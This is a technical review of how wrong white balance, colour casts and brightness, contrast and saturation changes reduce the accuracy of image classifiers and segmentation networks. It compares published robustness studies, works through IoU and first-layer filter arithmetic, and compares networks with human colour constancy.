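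A direct test would run the emulator on the well-balanced versions of the 518 raw files and compare its results with the real renderings of the same scenes. Both sets would contain the same objects at the same size, so any difference in accuracy would come from the emulator. Afifi and Brown did not include this comparison.

The camera-rendered loss is better evidence about real colour casts, while the ImageNet loss tells us more about a wide range of subjects. A reasonable estimate for networks of this generation is an average loss of roughly 6 to 11 points over a similar mix of settings. The 24-point loss on CIFAR-100 is probably too high for full-sized photographs.

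### Brightness and contrast

Other researchers changed one property of an image at a time, so their tests show how a white-balance error compares with other photographic faults. Most of their changes, however, are cruder than any a camera makes.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. An additional set for development includes changes in saturation, but neither set includes colour casts.

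AlexNet's error rate on the undamaged images was 43.5%. Averaged over the five strengths, it rose to 56.5% for brightness, 65.8% for saturation and 85.3% for contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich report other networks' errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's scores of 57 for brightness and 71 for contrast correspond to error rates of about 32% and 61%. Its error rate on the undamaged images was 23.9%, so it rose by about 8 percentage points for brightness and 37 for contrast.

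The average brightness change was about as harmful as the average white-balance error in Afifi and Brown's test, and the contrast change was more than three times as harmful. This ranking depends on how strong the designers made each change. Fog or glare can greatly reduce a photograph's contrast, while two photo-finishing styles differ much less.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, varied brightness in finer steps. They multiplied all three channels by a factor between 0.5 and 2.9 and clipped values above the maximum. A white-balance error also scales the channels, but by different amounts. Here the factor is the same for every channel, so there is no colour cast until clipping begins.

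ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.6% when pixel values were multiplied by 1.5, to 71.6% at a factor of 2 and to 53.9% at 2.9. Halving the values lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. These factors apply to finished images, whose pixel values are not proportional to light. If the tone curve is approximated as a power of 1/2.2, one stop of overexposure (twice the light) multiplies the values by about 1.4, and at that factor ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points. An ordinary exposure error therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than the average white-balance error in the ImageNet test.

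The networks' starting accuracies in this test are 6 to 15 points above the standard ones, which suggests that the sample included photographs from their training set. Networks may respond differently to changes in pictures they were trained on.

### Removing colour and adding a tint

De and Pedersen tested image classifiers on images with some or all of their colour removed. When they set the saturation to zero, which turns a photograph grey, their ResNet, whose accuracy matches the 152-layer version's, fell from 78.3% to 67.4%. GoogLeNet also lost 10.9 points, VGG-19 lost 15.1 and AlexNet lost 24.1.

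GoogLeNet lost 10.7 points to wrong white balance in Afifi and Brown's test, almost exactly what it lost when all colour was removed. Since that figure includes versions with hardly any cast, a strong cast probably harms GoogLeNet's accuracy more than removing colour does. AlexNet, by contrast, lost less than half as much accuracy from wrong white balance as from grey images.

Two of De and Pedersen's other changes support the idea that a tint does more harm than missing colour. In one, they set the blue–yellow channel to zero in CIELAB, a colour space that separates lightness from colour. Zero is neutral in that channel, so greys stay grey, and ResNet's accuracy was 69.8%. In the other, they set the blue-difference channel to zero in YCbCr, a format used in video and image files. This tinted the whole picture yellow, probably because 8-bit YCbCr stores a neutral colour as 128, and ResNet's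 accuracy was 57.9%. AlexNet scored 41.5% without the tint and 11.8% with it. The comparison is approximate because the two channels do not hold exactly the same information.

Setting hue to zero turned every coloured object a shade of red and reduced ResNet's accuracy by 10.7 points. The small colour inaccuracies from reducing each image to 64 colours lowered accuracy by less than 3 points in every classic network tested.

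The largest losses came from removing whole colour channels. With only the blue channel left, ResNet scored 18.6% and AlexNet 0.9%. Many of the wrong answers were underwater subjects, such as jellyfish, or night scenes. Blue-only images are also very dark, so the low scores are not purely an effect of colour.

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, blended a uniform colour over each image, leaving the picture visible. They tested 27 colours on 50,000 ImageNet images, though the networks' starting accuracies suggest that some of these images had been used in training. A mid-grey overlay reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3.9 points, from 85.8% to 81.9%. Blue and yellow overlays lowered it by 21 and 22 points, and green and magenta by 34 and 37. Five of the six networks did worse with green and magenta than with blue and yellow. The sixth,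 GoogLeNet, did worse with blue than with green or magenta.

### Which changes can a camera produce?

The table compares the losses in percentage points. Small differences between studies mean little because the networks started from different accuracies. The contrast figure is an average over five strengths.

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet | Source | Possible in an ordinary camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
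| Wrong white balance, average of ten versions | 11.2 | 11.1 | Afifi and Brown | Yes |
| Pixel values multiplied by 1.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 | Hu and colleagues | Yes, through overexposure |
| Altered contrast | 41.8 | 37 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Milder forms, or in fog and glare |
| All colour removed | 24.1 | 10.9 | De and Pedersen | Only in black-and-white mode |
| Blue overlay | 49.1 | 20.9 | Hu and Shi | No |
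| Green overlay | 60.0 | 34.1 | Hu and Shi | No |
| Only the blue channel left | 55.8 | 59.7 | De and Pedersen | Only under strongly blue light |

The most damaging tints are the ones a camera is least likely to produce. A green overlay turns black pixels green, whereas a white-balance error leaves them black. Removing a colour channel is like setting its gain to zero, which is far more extreme than confusing lamplight with daylight. Only scenes lit by saturated LEDs come close to losing a channel.

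Both white-balance test sets vary only between orange and blue, but the overlay results suggest that networks may be more sensitive to green and magenta. If so, the green cast of a poor LED or fluorescent tube could reduce accuracy more than an equally strong orange cast. Hu and Shi's overlays are too unlike a camera's errors to show how large the difference would be.

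## How much do semantic segmentation networks lose?

Three segmentation networks lost 2 to 3 points of IoU when Afifi and Brown gave them photographs with the wrong white balance. The ImageNet classifiers lost 10 to 11 points of top-1 accuracy. Segmentation therefore looks far less sensitive, although part of the difference comes from the metrics, because a point of IoU is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

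### The ADE20K test

Afifi and Brown used ADE20K, which contains indoor and outdoor scenes with each pixel labelled as one of 150 classes, such as wall, sky or grass. They used their emulator to make ten versions of each of the 2,000 validation images. As in the ImageNet test, the average understates the effect of strong colour casts.

Two of the networks, DilatedNet and RefineNet, were already trained on ADE20K's ordinary training images. DilatedNet's filters have gaps between their sampling points, so each one covers a wider area of the image. RefineNet combines coarse and fine features to produce a detailed map. Afifi and Brown trained the third network, SegNet, themselves. It compresses the image into a small set of features and then expands these into a full-sized map of labels.

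| Network | Loss of IoU, in points | Loss of pixel accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DilatedNet | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| RefineNet | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| SegNet | 2.8 (from 20.8 to 18.0) | 4.6 (from 60.3 to 55.7) |

Afifi and Brown published starting scores only for SegNet, so the relative losses for DilatedNet and RefineNet have to be estimated. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) measured mIoUs between 33.1% and 42.5% on unaltered ADE20K images for versions of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network. If DilatedNet and RefineNet started in the same range, they lost between 5% and 9% of their IoU, compared with 13% for SegNet. SegNet, the weakest of the three, may therefore have been the most sensitive to colour-constancy errors.

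### What one mistake costs

A classifier's single label is either right or wrong, while a segmentation network can mislabel part of a photograph and get the rest right. In the IoU of a class, the overlap consists of true positives (TP, pixels correctly given that class). The combined area also includes false positives (FP, pixels wrongly given it) and false negatives (FN, pixels of the class that the network missed):

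IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a photograph has 1,000 pixels: 500 of sky, 400 of grass and 100 of bare earth. With the correct white balance, a segmentation network labels every pixel correctly. An orange cast makes the grass look browner, and the network labels 100 of the grass pixels as earth.

| Class | True positives | False positives | False negatives | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
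| Grass | 300 | 0 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Earth | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

Pixel accuracy falls by 10 points, to 90%, but mIoU falls by 25 points, to 75%. Each mislabelled pixel lowers the IoU of two classes, because it counts as missing grass and as false earth. Earth has the lower score, even though the network labelled every earth pixel correctly, because 100 false pixels are a lot for such a small class. A classifier labelling the whole scene might still answer "meadow" and lose no accuracy, or it might get the photograph wrong.

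A segmentation network can get partial credit for a photograph, but this does not in itself make its average loss smaller. If it mislabels a tenth of the pixels in every photograph, it loses 10 points of pixel accuracy. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in ten also loses 10 points, in top-1 accuracy, but its errors are concentrated in those photographs.

The mean over classes can also hide a serious failure. On ADE20K, a class whose IoU falls from 0.5 to zero lowers the mean over 150 classes by only a third of a point. SegNet's loss of 2.8 points could come from a slight decline in every class or from about eight classes falling from 0.5 to zero. Afifi and Brown do not give results by class, so we cannot tell these cases apart.

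### Does segmentation fare better than classification?

Afifi and Brown remark that segmentation networks fare better than classifiers. They do lose fewer points, but a network with an IoU of 20.8 has far fewer points to lose than a classifier with an accuracy of 76.1%. SegNet's relative loss of 13% looks close to the 14% to 20% that the ImageNet classifiers lost.

That comparison exaggerates SegNet's loss, because each mistake counts twice in IoU but only once in top-1 accuracy. Pixel accuracy is the segmentation score that corresponds to top-1 accuracy, since both measure the share of labels that are correct. SegNet's pixel accuracy fell by 8% in relative terms, about half the relative fall in ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy.

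It is also possible to estimate what a classifier's IoU would be. Suppose that every class has N examples and that the classifier gets a share a of them right. If it also predicts each class wrongly as often as it misses it, then TP is aN, while FP and FN are both (1 − a)N. The formula becomes

IoU = a / (2 − a)

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the assumption that classes are equally large fits it well. ResNet-50's two IoU values in the table come from the formula.

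| Score | SegNet on ADE20K | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct labels, original images | 60.3% | 76.1% |
| Share of correct labels, wrong white balance | 55.7% | 65.0% |
| Relative loss | 8% | 15% |
| Mean IoU, original images | 0.208 | 0.614 |
| Mean IoU, wrong white balance | 0.180 | 0.481 |
| Relative loss | 13% | 22% |

On either measure, SegNet's relative loss was between half and two-thirds of ResNet-50's. Afifi and Brown's remark therefore holds, but SegNet's advantage is much smaller than the fourfold gap between 2.8 and 11.1 points.

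The remaining advantage may not come from segmentation itself, because the two tasks differ in more than their scores. ImageNet contains many classes that look alike, such as its breeds of dog, whereas most ADE20K classes are broader. SegNet also misclassified about 40% of the pixels to begin with, and those it got right were probably easier. Large areas of sky or wall may be recognisable from their position and surroundings even when their colour is wrong.

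The emulator may have exaggerated the loss on ADE20K, as it may have on CIFAR-10. Afifi and Brown could not check this for segmentation because their camera-rendered set has no pixel labels.

### Brightness, contrast and saturation

Kamann and Rother tested 12 networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes photographed from a car in and around Germany. The networks had been trained only on clean images. Kamann and Rother then altered the 500 validation images in 19 ways. For brightness, contrast and saturation, they used the methods from Hendrycks and Dietterich's classification benchmark, at five strengths each.

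The table shows the average loss over the five strengths for five of the networks. ResNet-50 and Xception-71 are alternative backbones for DeepLabv3+. The backbone is the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

| Network | Original mIoU | Brightness | Contrast | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | −15.9 | −36.0 | −30.5 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | −18.4 | −21.9 | −35.3 |
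| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | −10.6 | −19.9 | −31.5 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | −18.4 | −27.0 | −48.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | −5.0 | −19.0 | −10.2 |

Brightness was the least harmful of the three changes for all 12 networks, and saturation was the most harmful for ten of them. The networks performed well at the mildest level of each change, so the averages mostly reflect the stronger levels. This makes them a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary exposure error or a slightly more vivid photo-finishing style.

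DilatedNet, which appears in both studies, lost 15.9 points to the average brightness change on Cityscapes but only 2.3 to the average white-balance error on ADE20K. The datasets may explain part of this gap. Cityscapes consists of similar street scenes in ordinary weather, so its images cover a narrower range of lighting than ADE20K's. The brightness changes may also be stronger than the emulated white-balance errors.

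These results make it hard to claim that segmentation is always more robust than classification. As a classifier, ResNet-50 lost about 8 points of accuracy to brightness and 37 to contrast. DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone lost more to brightness (18.4 points of mIoU) but less to contrast (21.9 points). The double counting in IoU explains only part of the larger brightness loss, since by the formula above the classifier's drop in accuracy would correspond to about 10 points of IoU.

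The more accurate versions of DeepLabv3+ also tended to be more robust. From the weakest backbone to the strongest, mIoU on clean images rose from 72.0 to 78.6, and the loss from brightness changes fell from 20.3 points to 10.6. Kamann and Rother contrast this with classification, where robustness had barely improved as accuracy rose. The pattern did not extend to the other segmentation networks. PSPNet was slightly more accurate than the best DeepLabv3+ on clean images, but it lost one and a half times as much from saturation changes.

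GSCNN was the exception under saturation changes, losing only 10.2 points. Its separate branch for object outlines may make it less dependent on colour. It was no more robust in general, however, and image noise reduced its mIoU to between 3 and 30, depending on the type of noise.

These networks date from 2019 or earlier. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extends this kind of test to 76 trained segmentation models and 15 corruptions, including brightness and contrast, at the middle strength. It ranks each model by its lowest mIoU across the 15. Accuracy on clean images has improved faster than this worst score, and models with transformer backbones generally did better than those with convolutional ones. Since a model's worst score may come from noise or snow, the ranking does not measure sensitivity to light or colour.

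### Changes of hue

Unlike these tests, *CAM-Seg* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) includes changes in hue. It tests a segmentation model that generates a coloured map of the scene and then converts the colours into labels. The model, trained on Cityscapes, scored 70.2% precision on unaltered images. Precision here is the share of pixels assigned to a class that really belong to it, averaged over the classes.

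With moderate changes in brightness or contrast, it kept about 95% of that score, a loss of roughly 3.5 points. With shifts in saturation or hue, it kept about 90%, a loss of roughly 7 points. Both percentages are rounded and summarise results over a range of strengths, so the second loss is only approximately twice the first.

Ahmed and colleagues multiplied brightness and contrast by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Brightness factors between 0.75 and 1.25 had almost no effect, and more extreme factors had a slight effect. They also varied saturation from zero, which removes all colour, to twice the original. Removing colour lowered the score significantly, while doubling the saturation made little difference. The losses were smaller than for most of Kamann and Rother's networks, partly because Kamann and Rother included more extreme saturation changes.

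The hue shifts ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. On the usual scale, where 1 is a full turn of the colour wheel, these are rotations of up to 72 degrees, enough to turn green leaves yellow-orange. The model then confused objects with similar colours, which shows that it uses colour to separate some classes. But the test doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose under a colour cast, because hue rotations leave greys unchanged and so barely alter the roads, pavements and grey buildings that a cast would tint.

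### When colour identifies the class

Colour matters more when it is one of the main differences between the classes. Chaurakoti and Kar (2026), in *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping*, trained networks to outline diseased tissue in photographs of crops. In the version they tested most fully, a DeepLabV3+ network draws a rough map, and a diffusion model refines it by removing noise step by step. This version had an mIoU of 0.707 on unaltered images.

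| Change to the image | Loss of mIoU, in points |
|---|---|
| All colour removed | 25.9 |
| Fog | 8.2 |
| Shadow | 3.3 |
| Darker | 1.2 |
| Lower contrast | 1.0 |
| Brighter | 0.5 |
| Higher contrast | 0.3 |

Removing colour lowered the score more than 20 times as much as darkening did. The exact ratio means little, since removing colour is the most extreme change possible in saturation, while an image can be darkened by any amount. But removing colour caused a large loss, 37% of the original score. The network's outlines also became less accurate. Boundary-F1, which measures how well predicted outlines match the true ones to within a pixel, fell from 0.223 to 0.092 without colour and to 0.210 in darker images.

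The remaining mIoU of 0.448 may be close to complete failure. If the score averages two classes, diseased tissue and everything else, a network that found no disease could still score almost 0.5 because it would label the background correctly. But after Chaurakoti and Kar retrained the network on altered images, it scored 0.638 on greyscale ones even without colour, so shape and texture must also carry much of the information.

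A colour cast could harm this network either less or more than greyscale did. Yellowed and healthy leaves still differ in colour under a cast, but their colours move away from those the network learned. In De and Pedersen's classification tests, a yellow tint did more harm than a change that removed colour differences and left greys neutral. The average loss on ADE20K is therefore a poor estimate of the loss for a farmer who photographs leaves at sunset or under a greenhouse lamp.

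### Do synthetic changes predict results on real images?

Nearly all of these losses were measured on images that software had altered. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared such images with real ones. They tested Cityscapes-trained segmentation models on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a collection of street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

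For each pair of conditions, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | Average of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
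| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, but not for every condition. The result is weakest for light, where a straight-line relation between brightness scores and night scores accounts for only 7% of the variation (the squared correlation), compared with 75% for snow. One reason may be that the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker and adds noise and coloured lamps.

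Scores on synthetic and real changes can correlate strongly even when the synthetic change doesn't resemble the real one, because models that are better in general tend to score higher in both tests. This could explain why synthetic frost predicted results in real fog much better than synthetic fog did.

Correlation also doesn't measure how far scores fall. If three models score 70, 65 and 60 on synthetic snow and 40, 35 and 30 on real snow, the correlation is 1, although every real score is 30 points lower. Synthetic tests can therefore help us choose between models and still give a poor estimate of how often the chosen model will fail.

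None of the 15 corruptions is a colour cast, so the correlations do not apply directly to the white-balance emulator. But they show that each simulated change needs its own check against real images. For white balance, the test suggested for classifiers, which compares emulated images directly with camera-rendered ones, would also work for segmentation once the images had pixel labels.

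## Why does a colour cast change a network's answer?

A colour cast changes the pixel values from which a network computes its answer, and training on well-balanced photographs does little to teach the network to compensate. The first part of this explanation follows from arithmetic. For the second, experiments show that training images determine which colour changes a network tolerates, but the shortage of tinted photographs in standard datasets is an assumption, and Afifi and Brown did not measure it. Networks may also rely on colour more than they need to, which would make any colour error more harmful.

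### A tinted grey in the first layer

The first layer of a typical image network consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the photograph. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. A filter that covers only one pixel is enough to show the effect of a cast. Suppose its weights are 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. For a mid-grey pixel, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the result is

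1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

Because the weights add up to zero, every grey from black to white gives 0, and the filter responds only to colour. If an orange cast turns the grey into (0.6, 0.5, 0.35), the result becomes

1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175

Under a reddish colour cast, a neutral surface can produce a response of 0.175 in a filter that detects red. A reddish-brown surface with RGB values of (0.55, 0.40, 0.35) produces the same response in a well-balanced photograph, so later layers cannot tell the two surfaces apart from this filter alone.

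A cast can also erase a signal, because many networks set negative results to zero before passing them on. If a blue cast turns the brown surface into (0.40, 0.40, 0.45), the filter gives −0.025, which becomes zero, and the red signal from that surface is lost.

Filters that detect outlines are much less sensitive to a colour cast. Such a filter might average the three channels on each side of an edge and subtract one average from the other. For an edge between greys of 0.8 and 0.4, the result is 0.4. The orange cast above multiplies red by 1.2 and blue by 0.7, which lowers the result by only 3%, to 0.387. This helps explain why the classifiers and segmentation networks kept most of their accuracy.

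Whether a colour cast changes the label depends on how close the top two classes' scores were. Suppose a network scores "tabby" at 5.0 and "lynx" at 4.6, and each added unit of red signal lowers the "tabby" score by 1 and raises the "lynx" score by 2. A cast that adds 0.175 units of red changes the scores to 4.825 and 4.95, so the label becomes "lynx". If "tabby" had started a full point ahead, the label would have stayed the same.

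Afifi and Brown's examples show that a colour cast can change responses deep inside real networks. In the bee and rapeseed pair, changing the white-balance setting considerably changed which regions of the photograph ResNet-50 responded to most. In the corn and packet pair, it similarly changed the activation map of AlexNet's fifth layer, which shows how strongly the layer responds at each position. But a network that gives a different answer must have computed something different internally, so these maps do not identify the filters responsible.

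The three tinted cat images that ResNet-50 labelled "lynx", "doormat" and "cup" are better evidence that colour casts cause errors. After Afifi and Brown corrected the white balance, ResNet-50 labelled them "Egyptian cat", "tabby" and "Egyptian cat". Only the colours had changed, so the tints must have caused the mistakes.

### Why normalisation does not remove the cast

Most networks rescale their inputs and internal values, a step called normalisation. The usual kinds don't cancel a colour cast because they apply the same constants to every test photograph.

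A common preprocessing step for ImageNet networks subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values, then divides by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The tinted grey had 0.1 more red and 0.15 less blue than the neutral one. Subtracting the same numbers from both greys leaves these differences unchanged, and dividing turns them into 0.44 and −0.67. The example filter would still respond more strongly to the tinted grey, by 0.77 on the new scale.

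Batch normalisation rescales the responses inside the network. For a response x, it computes

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the responses, γ and β are numbers learned in training, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network normally uses averages stored from training, which don't reflect the new photograph's cast. With a stored mean of 0.02, a stored standard deviation of 0.1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the neutral grey's response of 0 becomes −0.2 and the tinted grey's 0.175 becomes 1.55.

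Recalculating the statistics from a batch of test images would help if all of them had the same cast, as when a photographer leaves the camera's white balance on Daylight indoors. In a mixed batch, one tinted photograph would have little effect on the average and would keep most of its cast.

Normalising each photograph by its own statistics is more effective. If a cast multiplies a channel by g, it also multiplies that channel's mean and standard deviation by g, and the gain cancels:

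(gx − gμ) / (gσ) = (x − μ) / σ

In finished photographs the cancellation is only approximate, because photo-finishing makes the cast more complicated than three gains. The method also removes information the network may need. A red brick wall that fills the frame has a high average red value, and subtracting that average makes the wall look neutral, the same mistake the grey-world method makes with a field of rapeseed. The method also removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, which may help to distinguish night from day.

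Instance normalisation applies the same idea to a network's internal responses, and batch-instance normalisation learns how to balance it with batch normalisation. Afifi and Brown note that batch-instance normalisation was not tested on images with incorrect white balance in the work that introduced it. We can infer from the formulas that stored constants let a cast through, but not whether per-image statistics would improve recognition overall.

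### Few tinted photographs to learn from

Web datasets probably contain few photographs with strong colour casts, because people tend to discard them, but Afifi and Brown did not count the casts in ImageNet or any other dataset.

Indirect evidence comes from a network that detects recoloured photographs. When Afifi and Brown gave it images rendered from raw files with the wrong white balance, it labelled them "recolored", although nobody had recoloured them after rendering. Such casts may have been rare among the untouched photographs in its training set. The published examples are too few to show how often the network makes this error.

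Experiments that vary the training images are more informative. Afifi and Brown found that networks trained with RGB or HSV jitter handled jittered test images best, while those trained with emulated white-balance errors handled white-balance errors best.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that the tolerance a network gains from training on distorted images can be very narrow. They trained versions of ResNet-50 to sort images into 16 broad categories. A version trained on one kind of noise recognised over 70% of images with that noise. Versions trained on many other distortions, including a different kind of noise, recognised only 11 to 14% of those images, when guessing would give about 6%. Training on photographs with one kind of colour variation may therefore prepare a network poorly for another.

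### How much do networks rely on colour?

A cast can do serious harm only if the network uses colour to choose its answer. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) tests how useful colour is for segmentation. The researchers trained networks on versions of Cityscapes with some information removed. In some, they smoothed away texture but kept outlines. In others, they removed the original shapes by filling random regions with textures. To isolate colour, they kept the photographs but had the network process one pixel at a time.

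They then tested the networks on ordinary street scenes, converting the scenes to greyscale for networks trained without colour. The table compares a convolutional network, which is built from sliding filters, with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image directly.

| Information available in training | Convolutional network, mIoU | Transformer, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.2 | 66.4 |
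| Shape and texture in greyscale | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Shape in greyscale | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Colour alone | 11.3 | Not tested |

Training without colour lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points when shape and texture were available, and made almost no difference on PASCAL Context, a set of varied indoor and outdoor photographs. Without texture, adding colour to shape raised the convolutional network's score from 27.9 to 42.2 on ordinary photographs. When Mütze and colleagues smoothed the test images in the same way as the training images, adding colour raised the score only from 45.0 to 48.5, so much of the 14-point gain came from coping with the switch to ordinary photographs.

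These results show what a network can learn, which may differ from what it relies on when every kind of information is available. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, even if another would work nearly as well. In Chaurakoti and Kar's crop-disease test, retraining the network on altered images recovered roughly three-quarters of the mIoU it had lost without colour. This is good evidence that the original network relied on colour more than it had to, although the retraining also included other changes and may have made the network better overall.

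The crop network's performance fell sharply, while greyscale training on Cityscapes reduced performance only slightly. This difference fits the idea that colour matters most for classes that differ mainly in colour. But the two tests differ in other ways too, so the idea is a plausible but unproven explanation for Afifi and Brown's results.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation*, tested networks already trained on ordinary images. To test shape, they smoothed away the texture. To test texture, they divided each picture into irregular cells and filled them with random pieces of the same picture. Both versions kept the colours.

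With 16 broad categories, ResNet-101 recognised 98.9% of the original images, 84.8% of the shuffled ones and 32.6% of the smoothed ones. Correct colours and outlines were not enough for this network. A transformer, ViT-B/16, recognised 69.9% of the smoothed images. On Cityscapes and ADE20K, segmentation transformers also tended to use shape better than convolutional networks did. Better use of shape might make transformers less sensitive to colour casts, but the study did not remove or change colour separately.

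### Can a network acquire colour constancy?

A network could use colour and still tolerate casts if it learned to allow for the colour of the light. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (2022), using images of an object floating in a computer-rendered room. The network had to pick the object's surface colour from 1,600 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. The images represented the signals of the human eye's three types of colour-sensitive cells instead of a camera's sRGB values.

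Flachot and colleagues trained ten copies of a small network under a wide range of natural lights and ten under a single standard daylight. On new images with the same kind of lighting as in training, the single-light networks were more accurate, at 86% compared with 76%. Under four lights not used to train either group, median accuracy across the colours was 80% for the networks trained under varied lights and zero for the others.

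The two groups had the same design, so the difference in how they named colours must come from the training images. An object classifier should suffer less from a colour cast, because it can also use shape and texture.

The networks that Flachot and colleagues trained under varied lights compensated better for some new lights than for others. On a constancy index where 1 means a correct answer and 0 means no compensation for the light, they averaged 0.86 under a yellowish light and 0.64 under a reddish one. Natural light varies mainly between yellow and blue, so red and green lights were rarer in training. A similar rarity could help explain why most of Hu and Shi's classifiers did worse with green and magenta overlays than with blue and yellow ones.

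The networks used the rest of the scene to judge the light. Removing six coloured patches from the back wall lowered the small network's accuracy from 80% to 40%, but lowered that of ResNet-50, trained on the same task, only from 100% to 95%. When Flachot and colleagues pasted an object lit by one light into a room lit by another, median accuracy fell to zero for every network. No viewer could be expected to solve this version, because the background gives false information about the light on the object. A white-balance error changes the object and its background together, so much of the information needed to compensate is still in the photograph.

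Flachot and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer. Constancy increased gradually through the small network's five layers, and no single layer removed the effect of the light. Many colours, especially dark ones, produced similar response patterns in the early layers and more distinct patterns in the later layers.

In the first of the small network's two final layers, the similarities between these patterns closely matched the arrangement of colours in the Munsell system, which reflects human perception. The match accounted for 91% of the variation, but never more than 53% in the larger networks, which were more accurate. A network can therefore achieve constancy without organising colours as people do. However, these networks learned to name colours, so their internal responses may not resemble those of an ImageNet classifier.

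In *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) compared a colour-constancy network with 20 people in two virtual-reality scenes. They had already adjusted part of the network using ordinary versions of those scenes. Each person memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, spent a minute getting used to a coloured light and then chose the matching lizard from five. The network estimated the surface colour of every pixel, and the researchers found which lizard colour best matched its estimates.

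They then disturbed parts of the scene that help reveal the colour of the light. The table shows the average change in the constancy index, in percentage points.

| Disturbance | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Surface under the lizard keeps the same apparent colour in every light | −19.1 | −16.6 |
| A bright object stays neutral in every light | −4.7 | −5.7 |
| Added objects shift the average colour against the light | −18.4 | −50.6 |
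| Recoloured surfaces shift the average colour against the light | −74.3 | −82.8 |

On a scale where 1 is the level of agreement among people, the network's agreement with them was 0.76, and the best classical method's was about 0.57. The network did much worse than people with the added objects, although Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that its score there was unstable because its estimates for the five lizards were close together.

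People and the network both lost most of their colour constancy when the surfaces changed colour to offset the colour of the light. More varied training would therefore not fully solve the problem, because some scenes give misleading information about their lighting.

When a network is trained to estimate surface colours, correcting for the colour of the light directly reduces its training error. For an ordinary classifier, this correction helps appreciably only if enough of the training photographs have colour casts. The accuracy a classifier keeps under a cast does not show that it has colour constancy, because outlines and texture remain and may be enough to identify the object.

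### Do people recognise falsely coloured objects better?

People can often recognise familiar things in the wrong colours, but their advantage over networks depends on the test. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people and three networks to recognise seven kinds of primate from 15 photographs of each. They laid full-strength red, green or blue over some of the test images. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 21.

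| | Natural colours | Colour overlay |
|---|---|---|
| People (median) | 18 | 17 |
| GoogLeNet | 17 | 11 |
| AlexNet | 16 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 5 |

Guessing would give three correct answers, so ResNet-50 was barely above chance. The ranking of the networks means little with so few images, but all three lost far more accuracy than the people did. The comparison somewhat favours people, who probably knew what a gorilla looked like before the experiment. They also viewed the pictures on a white screen, while the networks received only the pictures, and the white may have helped people recognise the overlay as a tint.

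Geirhos and colleagues got a different result when they replaced each colour with its opposite at the same brightness. People and three ImageNet networks performed similarly on both these images and greyscale ones. Swapping colours for their opposites leaves greys neutral, whereas an overlay tints them. The difference between the two studies therefore fits the first-layer calculation, in which a tint makes neutral surfaces register as coloured.

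Other differences could explain it. Geirhos and colleagues used broad categories such as "dog" and "car", which are easier to identify from shape than seven kinds of primate. Their photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks may already have learned from the same pictures in their normal colours. They also showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt visual processing, while van Dyck and Gruber let people take as long as they liked. Some of the human advantage with overlays may therefore come from having time to examine the picture and reason about it.

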